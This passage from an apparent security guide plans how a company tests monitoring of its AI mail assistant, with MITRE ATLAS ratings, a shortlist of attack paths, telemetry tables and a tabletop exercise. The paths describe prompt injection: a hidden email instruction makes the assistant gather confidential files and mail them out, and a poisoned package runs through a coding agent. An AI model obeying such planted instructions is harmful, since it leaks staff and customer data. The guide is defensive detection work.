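The investigators drew all four cases as one attack graph, in which paths that use the same technique meet. The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to call its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) says that the team deduced the choke points from this graph. The example company can do the same on paper. Tool calls appear in the email attack and in most attacks on coding agents, so a good log of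 them would help the company monitor several paths.

Four cases are very few, though, and researchers found or demonstrated all of them. A technique may recur in the graph because researchers like to look for it. The graph is much more useful for seeing how attacks on OpenClaw fit together than for estimating how often they happen.

The investigators estimated likelihood from the maturity rating that ATLAS gives each technique. MITRE added this rating, which has three levels, in September 2025. A *feasible* technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A *demonstrated* one has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. A *realized* one has been used in a real attack.

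Maturity is a reasonable substitute when there are no counts, but it measures the strength of the evidence for a technique rather than how often attackers use it. One documented attack is enough to make a technique "realized", and more attacks don't change the rating. Low ratings can also mislead. In the July 2026 data, MITRE rates reading a target's technical blog as only "feasible", although anyone with a browser can do it. Presumably nobody has documented a case in which it mattered.

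The steps of one path can also have different ratings. PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes ATLAS data, lists prompt injection as realized. The OpenClaw investigation gives the same rating to sending data out through an agent's tools, but rates collecting data from AI services as demonstrated. Even if every step were rated realized, an attacker might never have carried out all of them in one attack. The example company therefore rates each path as a whole, based on whether anyone has completed it and whether that was an attacker or a researcher.

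### Adding scores or multiplying them

The example company rates each path from 1 to 5 for prevalence and for consequence. How it combines the two ratings can change the order of the paths. For example, a path rated 5 for prevalence and 1 for consequence ranks above a path rated 2 and 3 if the company adds the ratings (6 versus 5), but below it if the company multiplies them (5 versus 6).

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, chose to add the factors in a risk score they developed at Anthropic. Multiplying them would resemble the calculation of expected loss, which is an attack's frequency times the damage it does, but one missing factor would reduce the whole score to zero. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim would score zero, though Anthropic wants to catch that person early. As they acknowledge, the drawback of adding is that the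 score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

A scale from 1 to 5 has no zero, so the example company doesn't have this problem. The right formula for its ratings depends on what one step on the scale means. Suppose each step up means ten times as many attacks, or ten times as much damage per attack. The path rated 5 and 1 is then a thousand times as frequent as the path rated 2 and 3, but each attack does a hundredth of the damage. The first path does ten times as much harm in total, so the sum ranks the two correctly. If a rating of 4 instead means exactly twice as much as a rating of 2, the product is correct. Most teams never decide what a step means, so they have little basis for choosing either formula.

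A practical check is to calculate both and see whether the shortlist changes. The company has five candidates, with invented ratings:

| Candidate path | Prevalence | Consequence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send out confidential files | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| A stolen access token opens the assistant's connected data | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
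| A poisoned package runs code through a developer's coding agent | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Text on a web page garbles an agent's summary | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| A false instruction in the assistant's memory skews later answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The same three paths rank highest with either formula. Only the fourth-place path differs, and the company is testing only three.

### The case against choosing by frequency

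Ranking by prevalence alone would have put the garbled summary first and left out the poisoned package. Some security people would object to starting from common attacks at all for this reason. Common attacks are often crude, existing defences may already stop them, and a single rare attack can do more damage than years of nuisances. The Top ATT&CK Techniques method doesn't address this objection, because it doesn't measure damage. Microsoft lists a damage measure among the improvements left for later.

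The study by Guru and colleagues is useful because it reports both frequency and risk for the same cases. It concerns attackers who use AI, so its percentages don't measure how often anyone will attack the assistant. The researchers examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They mapped each account's activity to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

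Malware development was the most common specific activity, found in 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique distinguished high-risk attackers as clearly. A defender who planned only around the common activities would have left out lateral movement.

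Part of the gap comes from how the score is defined, because the score includes damage and an attacker who is moving around inside a victim's network has already done some. The comparison is also limited to accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify techniques.

The most common activity in the study, writing malware, is also a poor guide for monitoring because attackers usually do it on their own computers, where the victim's monitoring can't detect it. A technique belongs in a monitoring test only if it leaves a trace the company could record, however common it is.

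Counting the techniques each account used also failed to identify the most dangerous attacker in the data, an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and it scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the agent carry out one stage of an attack after another by itself. A list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker connects them, which is a good reason to score and test whole paths.

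Choosing by severity also has a problem, because the ranking of rare attacks depends heavily on a guess about how often they happen. Suppose a nuisance attack costs the example company $2,000 and happens 20 times a year, for a yearly loss of $40,000. A $10 million disaster that happens once in 50 years has an expected yearly loss of $200,000, five times as much. If it happens once in 500 years, the expected yearly loss is $20,000, half as much as the nuisance. Nobody at the company can tell which of these two rates is closer to the truth. People can also imagine any number of disasters, and a shortlist based on severity alone tends to favor the ones described most alarmingly.

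A sensible compromise is to give most test slots to frequent attack paths and reserve some for rare, severe ones. The team should decide how many slots to reserve before it scores any paths. Even frequent paths should have to meet a minimum severity, or harmless pranks will fill their slots.

The example company reserves one of its three places for the path with the worst consequence. It rules out the garbled summary because the consequence is too small. The email path and the stolen token take the two places for frequent attacks, and the poisoned package takes the reserved one. The package would have narrowly qualified on its scores anyway. But if the team had rated its prevalence 1 instead of 2, the product of its scores would have been 5, and the memory attack would have replaced it. The company shouldn't let the test of its most damaging path depend on a one-point difference in a guess.

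### The example company's shortlist

From here on, the three paths are called A, B and C. Each path's weight is its share of the company's concern, and the weights add up to 1.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Step 1 | An outsider emails an employee a message with a hidden instruction | An attacker steals an access token from a service connected to the assistant's data | An attacker publishes a poisoned version of a software package |
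| Step 2 | The assistant reads the message during a routine task | The attacker connects with the token | A developer's coding agent installs the package |
| Step 3 | The assistant searches the shared documents for confidential files | The attacker searches the mail and documents | The package runs code with the developer's rights |
| Step 4 | The assistant mails the files to an outside address | The attacker exports the data in bulk | The code collects saved keys and sends them out |

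The weights are illustrative. The team divided the prevalence ratings of 4, 3 and 2 by their total to get 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, then rounded in favour of A, the only path with attempts in the team's own records. A weight isn't the probability of an attack, and a team that distrusts its ratings could weight all three paths equally.

Path A has the weakest record of actual harm. The 20 injected emails in the company's mail were attempts of any kind, and few of them may have aimed to steal files. The closest case in ATLAS is the researchers' demonstration with ChatGPT. Path A still gets the largest weight because anyone with an employee's email address can try it repeatedly at almost no cost. A team that gave more weight to proven harm could reasonably put B first.

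Path B has already affected hundreds of organisations. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens for Drift, an AI chat product from Salesloft, to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and customer records. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems. The attackers didn't need to inject anything into a model, because a valid token gave them the access that each customer had already granted to Drift. At the example company, the theft in step 1 would probably take place on a supplier's systems, so the company's own monitoring could not detect the attack until step 2.

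Path C is based on the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used package that lets software call AI models from many suppliers. Attackers published versions of it containing code that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. The attack worked on people as well as agents, but agents may make it easier. A developer might notice that a new version is an hour old, but a coding agent may install whatever its task seems to need without anyone looking, on a computer that holds keys to the company's source code.

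Testing the three paths takes different skills and records. For path A, the team needs records of what the assistant read and which tools it called. Path B hardly involves the model, so the evidence will be in the logs of the mail and document services. For path C, the team needs records from developers' computers, which may belong to a different department.

### Setting a review date

A shortlist based on this year's attacks will eventually be out of date, so the team sets the next review date when it chooses the shortlist. Three months is a reasonable interval for AI systems, because a yearly review would leave the team testing an old list for most of the year. ATLAS changes every month, and Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the phase of work that ended in April 2026.

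The team should hold the review early if the assistant gets a new tool or connection, if the company's own logs show a kind of attack that isn't on the list, or if ATLAS changes a rejected technique from "demonstrated" to "realized". It keeps the rejected candidates on file, with their ratings and the reason for each rejection, so that it can reconsider them. The entry for the memory attack might read: "Prevalence 2, consequence 3. Only researchers have demonstrated it. Reconsider if an attacker uses it, or if staff start relying on the assistant's memory."

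Each review can change the paths, but if the company replaced all three every quarter, it could not tell whether its monitoring was improving. A path should therefore stay on the list at least until the team has fixed any problems the test exposed and tested the path again.

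## Writing down what monitoring should show at each step

Before running either exercise, the example company's security team writes down what monitoring should show and dates the document. Suppose the team tests path A, and an analyst opens the alert three hours after the assistant mails out a confidential file. If the team never set a time limit, it can easily decide that three hours is about what it expected. If no alert fires, someone may say that the rule only ever covered human users, and nobody can check whether that is true once the result is out.

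A written prediction also helps the team notice when monitoring catches an attack by luck. Suppose the team predicts an alert from its rule about unfamiliar recipients, but the stolen file is very large and an old rule about large attachments raises the alert instead. Without the prediction, the team might count this as a success and not notice that the recipient rule failed. The next attacker may send a small file, which the attachment rule would miss.

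For each step of a path, the team writes seven entries: the step, the telemetry it should leave, where the company stores that telemetry and for how long, the rule that checks it, the alert the rule should raise, the time limit for acting on the alert, and the person who acts. The team also writes down which of the five outcomes, from "not recorded" to "contained", these entries imply.

Each entry has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong, such as "an analyst opens the alert within 15 minutes" rather than "the team will notice quickly." Where the team has no alert rule for a step, it should write "none" as the expected alert. If the test then leaves a record but triggers no alert, the prediction is correct even though the monitoring is poor, so a high share of correct predictions is weak evidence of good coverage.

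### Which records reveal a prompt injection

To fill in the telemetry entries, the team needs to know what traces each attack leaves. Zhang and colleagues cover 14 categories of threat. They number the stages of a request from the user's prompt (stage 1) to the delivered answer (stage 8), and for each attack they list the stages where it appears and the records that would reveal it. They also describe three ways an injected instruction can get in.

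| How the instruction gets in | Stages | Records to keep | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types it | 1 (prompt) and 3 (client passes the prompt to the model) | The raw text of the prompt | Phrases that cancel earlier rules, or characters that imitate the markers between parts of a prompt |
| The model retrieves it from stored documents | 3* (an optional lookup after stage 3) | Each document's identifier, search rank, source, author and age, plus the retrieved text and a hash of it | A recent unexplained change, or a document that keeps turning up before safety violations |
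| A tool or service returns it | 2 (list of tools), 3, 5 (tools run) and 6 (final prompt) | The output, its format and its position in the prompt | Unexpected fields, very long text, or commands where the client expects data |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and identical texts always give the same code. In one of the paper's examples, a product review tells the agent that the user has authorised a tip and instructs it to call the payment tool. Once an analyst has found that review, they can use its hash to find every other conversation that retrieved the same passage.

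In path A, the hidden instruction reaches the assistant as output from the mail tool, so the log has to include that output. Models tend to give more weight to text near the end of a prompt, so an injected email is more likely to succeed if the client places it last.

The scheme leaves out weaknesses of ordinary software, so it offers little for path B, where the team relies on ATT&CK's lists of data components instead. The position paper that proposes the scheme also doesn't measure how many injections each record would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

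The same paper argues that red-team testing cannot replace monitoring, because testing is "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory". A test lasts a few days and covers the attacks its planners thought of, while attackers keep adapting to the system in daily use. This is right, but monitoring is anticipatory too, since someone has to imagine an attack before deciding which record would reveal it. The paper also treats red teaming as a search for weaknesses in the application. When a company tests its monitoring, it learns whether the absence of an alert means that nothing happened, which it can't learn by adding more monitoring.

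OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, similarly points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The team therefore records the normal volume of each log beside its prediction. The assistant reads 400,000 outside emails a month, or about 13,000 a day, so a working day with only 200 in the log probably means that logging has broken.

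### Signals from wording and signals from actions

Some warning signs depend on how the attacker words the instruction, such as a match with a list of suspicious phrases or a classifier alert that a tool's output resembles a command. Others depend on what the assistant does, such as which files it opens and whom it writes to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a payment tool that normally handles less than $1,000 and suddenly receives a request for far more. Another example is an account with few rights that starts a tool call requiring many.

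Records of actions are more reliable than records of text when an attacker changes the wording. The sender of the email in path A can phrase the instruction in many ways, but the theft succeeds only if the files reach a place where the attacker can read them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call filtering on words alone fragile because attackers can disguise a text and keep its meaning. Because the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, as they also point out, a filter that checks only the text can't tell the two cases apart.

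Rules about actions can also produce fewer false alarms. Suppose a phrase filter wrongly flags one harmless email in 1,000. In a month with 400,000 emails, it would raise about 400 false alerts and at most 20 real ones, so fewer than one alert in 20 would be real. Now suppose the assistant sends 3,000 messages with attachments to outsiders in the same month, and 1% of them go to a domain that nobody at the company has emailed before. A rule that flags new domains would raise 30 alerts, or about one a day. Most of those would be harmless too, but an analyst would have time to check them.

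Action signals come late. The new-domain alert fires after the files have left, while a phrase filter may catch the email before the assistant reads it. The new-domain rule would also miss files sent to a genuine supplier whose mailbox the attacker had taken over. The company uses both kinds of signal, but it treats the wording as an early warning and doesn't rely on it. To limit delays, Zhang and colleagues suggest running quick fixed checks on everything and asking a language model to examine only the risky or ambiguous cases.

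### Linking a prompt to a tool call, an account and a connection

An alert at step 4 of path A shows the analyst that the assistant mailed a file to a stranger. To find out why, the analyst has to work back through the logs of several systems to the email that caused it, so those logs must share identifiers.

| From | To | Field that links them |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection to an outside mail server | Sent message | Message identifier, which the mail server logs beside the receiving server's address |
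| Sent message | Tool call | The same message identifier, in the result that the mail tool returned |
| Tool call | Model's answer | Tool call identifier, which appears in both records |
| Model's answer | Prompt and the rest of the conversation | Response identifier and conversation identifier |
| Conversation | Employee | Account name, logged when the conversation starts |
| Conversation | Email with the hidden instruction | Identifier of each email the assistant read |

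If a link is missing, the analyst has to match records by time. The assistant reads more than nine outside emails a minute on average, and more in working hours, so several emails would usually match.

OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for many of these fields. It records each operation, such as a call to a model, as a span with a start and an end. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the conversation, the model's response, the tool call and the server that the request went to. That server runs the AI model, so an analyst won't find the attacker's mail server in that field. The standard fields for a tool call don't include an account either, so the company has to add one. Preferably, it should add both the employee's account and the account that the tool used, because an analyst needs both to spot a low-privilege user starting a high-privilege action.

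The default settings are a bigger problem. Under the conventions, software records prompts, answers, tool arguments, tool results and lists of retrieved documents only if the operator opts in. With the defaults, the log for step 4 would show that the assistant called its mail tool at 10:42 but not the recipient's address, which the rule about new domains needs.

The conventions are also still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, and version 1.40 was the first to include a standard record of document retrieval, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions out of its main collection so that the group responsible could update them at its own pace (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). On 21 August, the new collection still had "Development" status and no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry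 GenAI Conventions*, 2026). Wang recommends using the conventions anyway, but treating the fields a system produces as a versioned interface that needs testing. At the example company, this means writing the version number beside each rule, because a rule that looks for an old field name may stop matching after an update.

### What suppliers' logs leave out

The example company runs the assistant's client software and rents the model from a supplier. It can record everything it sends to the model and everything that comes back, but it can't see how the model produced its answer or what the supplier's filters detected.

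On path A, the email, the search and the outgoing message all pass through the company's client, so the company can log them there. Zhang and colleagues say rigorous audit logging is infeasible for a customer with no access to a model's inner workings, and they ask cloud providers to open up more. This is too pessimistic for path A but fits better when a supplier runs the whole assistant. In the ChatGPT demonstration in ATLAS, for instance, the data left from OpenAI's servers.

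Customers of a packaged assistant depend on the supplier's log. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records who used it, when and where, and which files or other resources Copilot accessed. Each message has an identifier, and another field shows whether a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to talk the model out of its rules). Microsoft's description of that field mentions only the prompt, so a customer should check whether an instruction hidden in a retrieved email would also set it. The log omits the full text of prompts and answers. Microsoft's guide to AI incidents sends investigators to separate tools for that text, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

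Even a field that the supplier documents can be incomplete. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that, until Microsoft fixed the problem, the audit records omitted some of the files Copilot had read. The site tested the fix and found that the log now included the missing details. Before the fix, a customer who predicted that the log would list every file would have been wrong and could not have discovered the error from the log.

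Coverage can also depend on where a company rents its model. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces transcripts of whole sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, including prompts, tool calls and the verified user. The beta version leaves out sessions that run on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Some records also don't exist until someone turns on logging. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, exports no OpenTelemetry events until an administrator enters a destination. Anthropic's training material advises customers to set up recording before staff get access, because nobody can fill in the missing records later. A prediction should therefore include the date each log began.

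### How long to keep prompts

Storage costs depend heavily on how a company stores prompts. An agent often sends the whole conversation so far to the model with each call, so a log of complete prompts contains the same email many times. If the assistant makes ten model calls for each of the month's 400,000 emails and the average prompt is 100 kilobytes, the log grows by 400 gigabytes a month. The emails themselves, at 10 kilobytes each, would take up 4 gigabytes. For production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only references in the telemetry. A company can then store each email once and restrict who can read it.

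Privacy is the tighter constraint for a mail assistant. Staff mail contains medical details, pay disputes and messages from outsiders who have never heard of the assistant. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data only as long as the purpose it is used for requires. The regulation sets no general time limit, so the company has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

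Logs that contain prompts are also worth stealing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent whose log contains a customer's card number in plain text. They suggest tracking what share of sensitive fields the software masks before storage, and monitoring who opens the logs. Turning off content recording doesn't remove all personal data. Anthropic's Cowork export includes email addresses, folder paths and error messages whatever the content setting, and an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it.

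The example company keeps prompt text for 30 days and the other fields for 180 days, which is also Microsoft's default for Copilot audit logs. When an alert fires, the system copies the text of that conversation into a case file, which the company keeps until the investigation ends. The system also stores a hash of each email the assistant reads, so analysts can trace exact copies of an injected email after the text has expired. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so this method misses altered copies.

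Under this compromise, if someone discovers an attack on day 45, the assistant's log will show which files went where but not the text that the model received. For path A, the mail archive should still hold the original email. But if a coding agent read a web page, there may be no other copy of the text, because the site's owner can change the page at any time. The company may want to keep the text of web pages for longer, especially since they usually contain less private information than mail.

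### The completed prediction for path A

The security team fills in the table with the people who run the mail and document systems. The periods, thresholds and time limits are invented.

| | Step 1: the email arrives | Step 2: the assistant reads it | Step 3: the assistant searches shared documents | Step 4: the assistant mails files out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected telemetry | Sender, message identifier and full text | Conversation, employee's account, message identifier and text passed to the model | Search terms and identifiers of the files found ("assumed, never checked") | Recipient, file names, message identifier and tool call identifier |
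| Storage | Mail archive, 1 year | Assistant log, 30 days for text and 180 days for other fields | Document service log, 180 days | Assistant log and mail server log, 180 days |
| Rule | A1: the email contains text that a human reader can't see, or text addressed to an AI | None | A3: one conversation retrieves more than 20 confidential files | A4: the assistant sends an attachment to a domain nobody at the company has written to |
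| Expected alert | "Possible injection", low priority | None | "Unusual retrieval", medium priority | "File sent to new domain", high priority |
| Time limit | Open within 1 working day | None | Open within 30 minutes | Open within 15 minutes, suspend the assistant's mail access within 30 |
| Who acts | Mail administrator | Nobody | Analyst on duty | Analyst on duty |
| Predicted outcome | Investigated | Recorded | Investigated | Contained |

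Each time limit starts when its step happens. Step 2 has no rule because reading mail is the assistant's job, and an injected email looks like any other in a record of actions. Step 2 still has telemetry so that an analyst can later work back from step 4.

The team can add technique names to the table so that others can compare it with their own. In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE uses "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect", "Data from AI Services" and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool", which fit steps 2, 3 and 4. The investigation's list of countermeasures is a poor guide to what to log, because MITRE suggests telemetry logging there only against attempts to poison an agent's memory or conversation.

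For most cells, someone on the team has opened the log or the rule and confirmed that it exists. This is a much weaker check than a test, since it doesn't show that rule A4 would fire during an attack. Nobody has done even this check for the cell marked "assumed, never checked". Another department runs the document service and wrote rule A3 from the maker's documentation, which lists file identifiers among the fields. Nobody has looked at a record of one of the assistant's searches to see whether it contains those identifiers. If it doesn't, A3 has nothing to count, and the outcome of step 3 will be "recorded" at best.

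The team should ask the other department for a sample record, which would settle the matter in minutes. Until it gets one, the mark stays in the table, and the red-team test should cover that cell as a suspected gap.

The time limits should also be checked before anyone agrees to them. If a hijacked assistant sent a message every 30 seconds, it could send 60 before the 30-minute limit for suspending its mail access. If the company can't accept that, it needs software that pauses the assistant's outgoing mail as soon as A4 fires, since asking analysts to work faster won't help much. The prediction should then name that software as the one that acts.

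For path B, the team expects no record of the token theft, because it happens at another company. It expects an alert when the attacker uses the token from an unfamiliar address, and it expects an analyst to open that alert within 30 minutes. The attacker's searches should be recorded but raise no alert. The bulk export should then raise a second alert, and the analyst should cancel the token within 30 minutes of the start of the export.

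For path C, the team expects no record when the attacker publishes the poisoned package. It expects records but no alerts when the coding agent installs the package and the package's code runs. It expects an alert only when a developer's computer sends data to an unfamiliar address. An analyst should open that alert within 30 minutes, but the attacker may already be using the stolen keys by then.

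## Running the tabletop exercise

The prediction for path A depends on an analyst suspending the assistant's mail access within 30 minutes, and on two alert rules, A3 and A4, that nobody at the example company has ever seen fire. A tabletop exercise can show whether the analyst knows how to suspend the access and is allowed to. It also gives the red team a list of assumptions to test, including that the two rules work.

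### The standard guidance

NIST's website still carries the 2006 edition of the guide by Grance and colleagues, which covers exercises within a single organisation. The other standard American guide is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It replaced a 2013 edition and covers many kinds of exercise, from seminars to live operations. FEMA reviews it every six years or as needed, so a review is due in 2026, but the guide's web page still lists February 2020 as the latest revision.

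The programme is still in use. According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA wants to keep its reporting forms and expects 253 state, local and tribal governments to spend 14,458 hours a year on 471 responses, or about 31 hours each. A report of two or three pages is enough for a company with no grant conditions.

In the NIST guide, Grance and colleagues want every tabletop exercise to check the response plan, the participants' roles and how those roles depend on each other. The guide's age matters less than this focus on response, because people discuss a hijacked assistant in much the same way as its sample emergencies, a power failure and a fire. A response plan usually begins when somebody has noticed the attack, so a company could follow the guide closely, hold an excellent exercise and never learn that its monitoring would have missed the attack.

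### The CISA exercises of 2024

The best-known tabletop exercises on AI security had a different purpose. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran them through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which works with companies and other governments.

The first exercise took place in June 2024. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent people. A participant from Cisco lists the FBI and the National Security Agency among the government bodies present.

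The exercise simulated a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details of its three modules at the time, the news site CyberScoop reported. The discussion with industry covered what counts as an AI-related incident, what information to share about one, and how companies and government can best work together. Part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary with companies new to the field.

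In September 2024, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their operations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on both events, now gives the scenario for the first exercise but not the second. It also lists four objectives, which cover information sharing, companies' response procedures, and improvements to response plans and cooperation, but not whether anyone's monitoring would have detected the incident.

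This was a sensible choice for a meeting of dozens of organisations, which could hardly have shared their logs with each other. CISA told Axios that one benefit was learning whom to call at each company, while the companies learned whom to call in government. But a company that used the same format for its own staff would mostly be practising how to contact people.

The playbook came out in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It focuses on information sharing, the exercises' main concern. According to CISA, it sets out a voluntary process for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains the legal protections for sharing and what the agency does with the information it receives.

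The organizations behind the playbook have weakened since then. In July 2025 the collaborative lost more than 100 contractors when a contract lapsed, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its workforce by May 2026, although its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) notes that the task force does not include CISA.

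The future of the law that protects companies when they share such information is also uncertain. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025 (Federal News Network, *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*, 2025). In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

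CISA has moved its press release about the playbook to an archive of material that "may not reflect current policy or programs". Archiving the announcement doesn't mean the agency has withdrawn the playbook, but a company whose response plan relies on it should check the contact details and ask its lawyers about the current protections before the exercise.

### Planning the session

Grance and colleagues suggest starting to plan at least a month ahead for a simple exercise and three months ahead for a large one. The example company needs the month mainly to get the right people into one room. It can adapt its paperwork from a fill-in manual that CISA (2024) publishes for the information technology sector.

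The security team takes the exercise's objectives from entries in its prediction table that depend on people. "Find out whether the analyst on duty can suspend the assistant's mail access within 30 minutes" is a better objective than "improve readiness for AI incidents" because the team can tell afterwards whether the exercise met it. The team also decides in advance what would count as an answer, so that the note-taker knows what to write down.

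Each participant should be able to answer questions that the others can't. Two analysts from security operations know which alerts they open and which they ignore. The manager responsible for the assistant knows what it may do and who can switch it off. An engineer knows what the client software logs, and the administrators of the mail and document services can open logs of activity that the assistant's records don't cover. Someone from legal knows when the company must tell a customer about a leak, and someone from communications knows what happens to complaints from outside. Someone from the model's supplier should also join, at least by phone, since only the supplier can say what it records and how quickly it would answer a request.

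Grance and colleagues recommend separate sessions for senior managers and operational staff first, then a joint one. This is especially useful for a monitoring exercise, because an analyst may hesitate to admit in front of the chief executive that nobody reads a certain queue. The managers can use their own session to discuss whether to shut down an assistant that 5,000 people use.

The facilitator works with a note-taker who records the answers. Both need to know the response plan and the prediction table well. The facilitator preferably shouldn't be the person who wrote the detection rules, because that person may find it hard to accept that one of the rules is useless.

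The facilitator begins with the ground rules. Participants describe only the tools they have today, not ones they plan to buy. They answer only for systems they work with, and "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Nobody gets into trouble for a gap. Participants also accept the scenario as it stands. Grance and colleagues recommend short scenarios because long, detailed ones tempt people to pick them apart. They also suggest seating people away from their immediate teammates so that they think for themselves.

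### Showing only what monitoring would show

In an ordinary tabletop exercise, the facilitator might open with "an attacker has hijacked the assistant and stolen 26 files". The participants then discuss how to respond, without having to do the hardest part, which is detecting the attack.

To test monitoring, the facilitator keeps the true course of the attack on a separate sheet. Participants learn about the attack only through injects, which are pieces of information the facilitator hands over at set times. Each inject contains only what the company's existing monitoring or an outsider would have given them. If participants want to know more, they have to say how they would find out.

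The facilitator doesn't know whether rule A4 would fire, so delivering its alert just because the prediction table lists it would assume that the rule works. The example company therefore delivers an alert only if the rule behind it has fired before, on a real event or in a test. Rule A1, which looks for hidden text in incoming mail, fires most days, so participants get its alert. They get no alerts from rules A3 and A4, which haven't fired before. Withholding those alerts makes participants find out what they would have left if the rules failed, though it isn't evidence that the rules would fail in an attack.

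When someone says "we would see that", the note-taker records it as a claim to test. The facilitator then asks which log would show it, what search would find it, and who can run that search. An analyst might answer that the mail server log would show the assistant's message to a stranger, and that the search would look for messages from the assistant's account to domains the company has never written to. The group may then find that analysts can't search that log themselves and have to ask the mail administrator, who is unavailable after five.

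Participants can check some claims during the exercise. An administrator with a laptop can take two minutes to find a message that the assistant sent that morning and see whether the log includes the recipient. Tabletop exercises are usually pure discussion, but this check is worth including because it replaces an opinion with a fact. The red team still has to test whether a rule would act on the record.

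Some claims about defences fail when someone asks for the details. In a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), one team planned attacks on a swarm of drones that guards a base with the help of an AI agent, and another team planned its defence. In one attack, intruders dressed as friendly troops so that the drones would raise no alert. This failed because the defenders had planned for tags that identify friendly forces. In another, intruders wore printed patterns designed to fool the drones' image recognition. The defenders had considered countermeasures, but only a practical test could settle whether they would work. A third attack succeeded because the defenders had no answer to ambiguous signals that lured the drones away from the real threat.

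The attackers came up with 21 attacks, and the defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them despite using a systematic method to look for attacks. Ten attacks were at least partly successful. This was a single game about a single invented system, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. The people who run a system tend to imagine the attacks they have already prepared for, so the example company should ask someone who thinks like an attacker to review the scenario before the session.

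### Path A in 90 minutes

Tabletop exercises typically last two to eight hours, according to Grance and colleagues. The example company allows 90 minutes because it is covering one attack path with people who already know the response plan. The first ten minutes go to introductions and ground rules.

The facilitator's private sheet has four entries. At 09:10 on Tuesday, an email with a hidden instruction reaches an employee in purchasing. At 10:40 the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the assistant reads the email. At 10:41 it searches the shared documents and retrieves 26 confidential files. At 10:42 it emails them to an address at a domain nobody at the company has written to before.

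The participants see none of this. They receive six injects:

| Minute | Time in the scenario | What participants receive | What the facilitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tuesday 09:10 | A low-priority "Possible injection" alert, in a queue with several others | Who opens it, when, and what do they do next? |
| 20 | Tuesday 11:00 | No new alert | What is anyone looking at now? |
| 28 | Tuesday 17:00 | No new alert, and the analysts' shift changes | What goes in the handover note? |
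| 36 | Wednesday 09:30 | An email from a customer to the company's general contact address. A stranger has sent the customer a page of its own confidential contract | Who reads this mailbox, and how does the message reach security? |
| 50 | Wednesday 10:30 | The mail server's record of Tuesday's message | Why did the assistant send this, and who can stop it from sending more? |
| 62 | Wednesday 12:00 | A request from the customer's lawyer for a list of every file that left, by 17:00 | Which records would make that list complete? |

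The first inject exposes a problem with a time limit that had looked reasonable. The mail administrator has one working day to open an A1 alert and expects to reach this one at about four in the afternoon, delete the email, and close the alert. Opening the alert at four would meet the target in the prediction table, but the assistant read the email at 10:40. When asked whether anyone would check if the assistant had already read it, the administrator says the procedure doesn't include that step.

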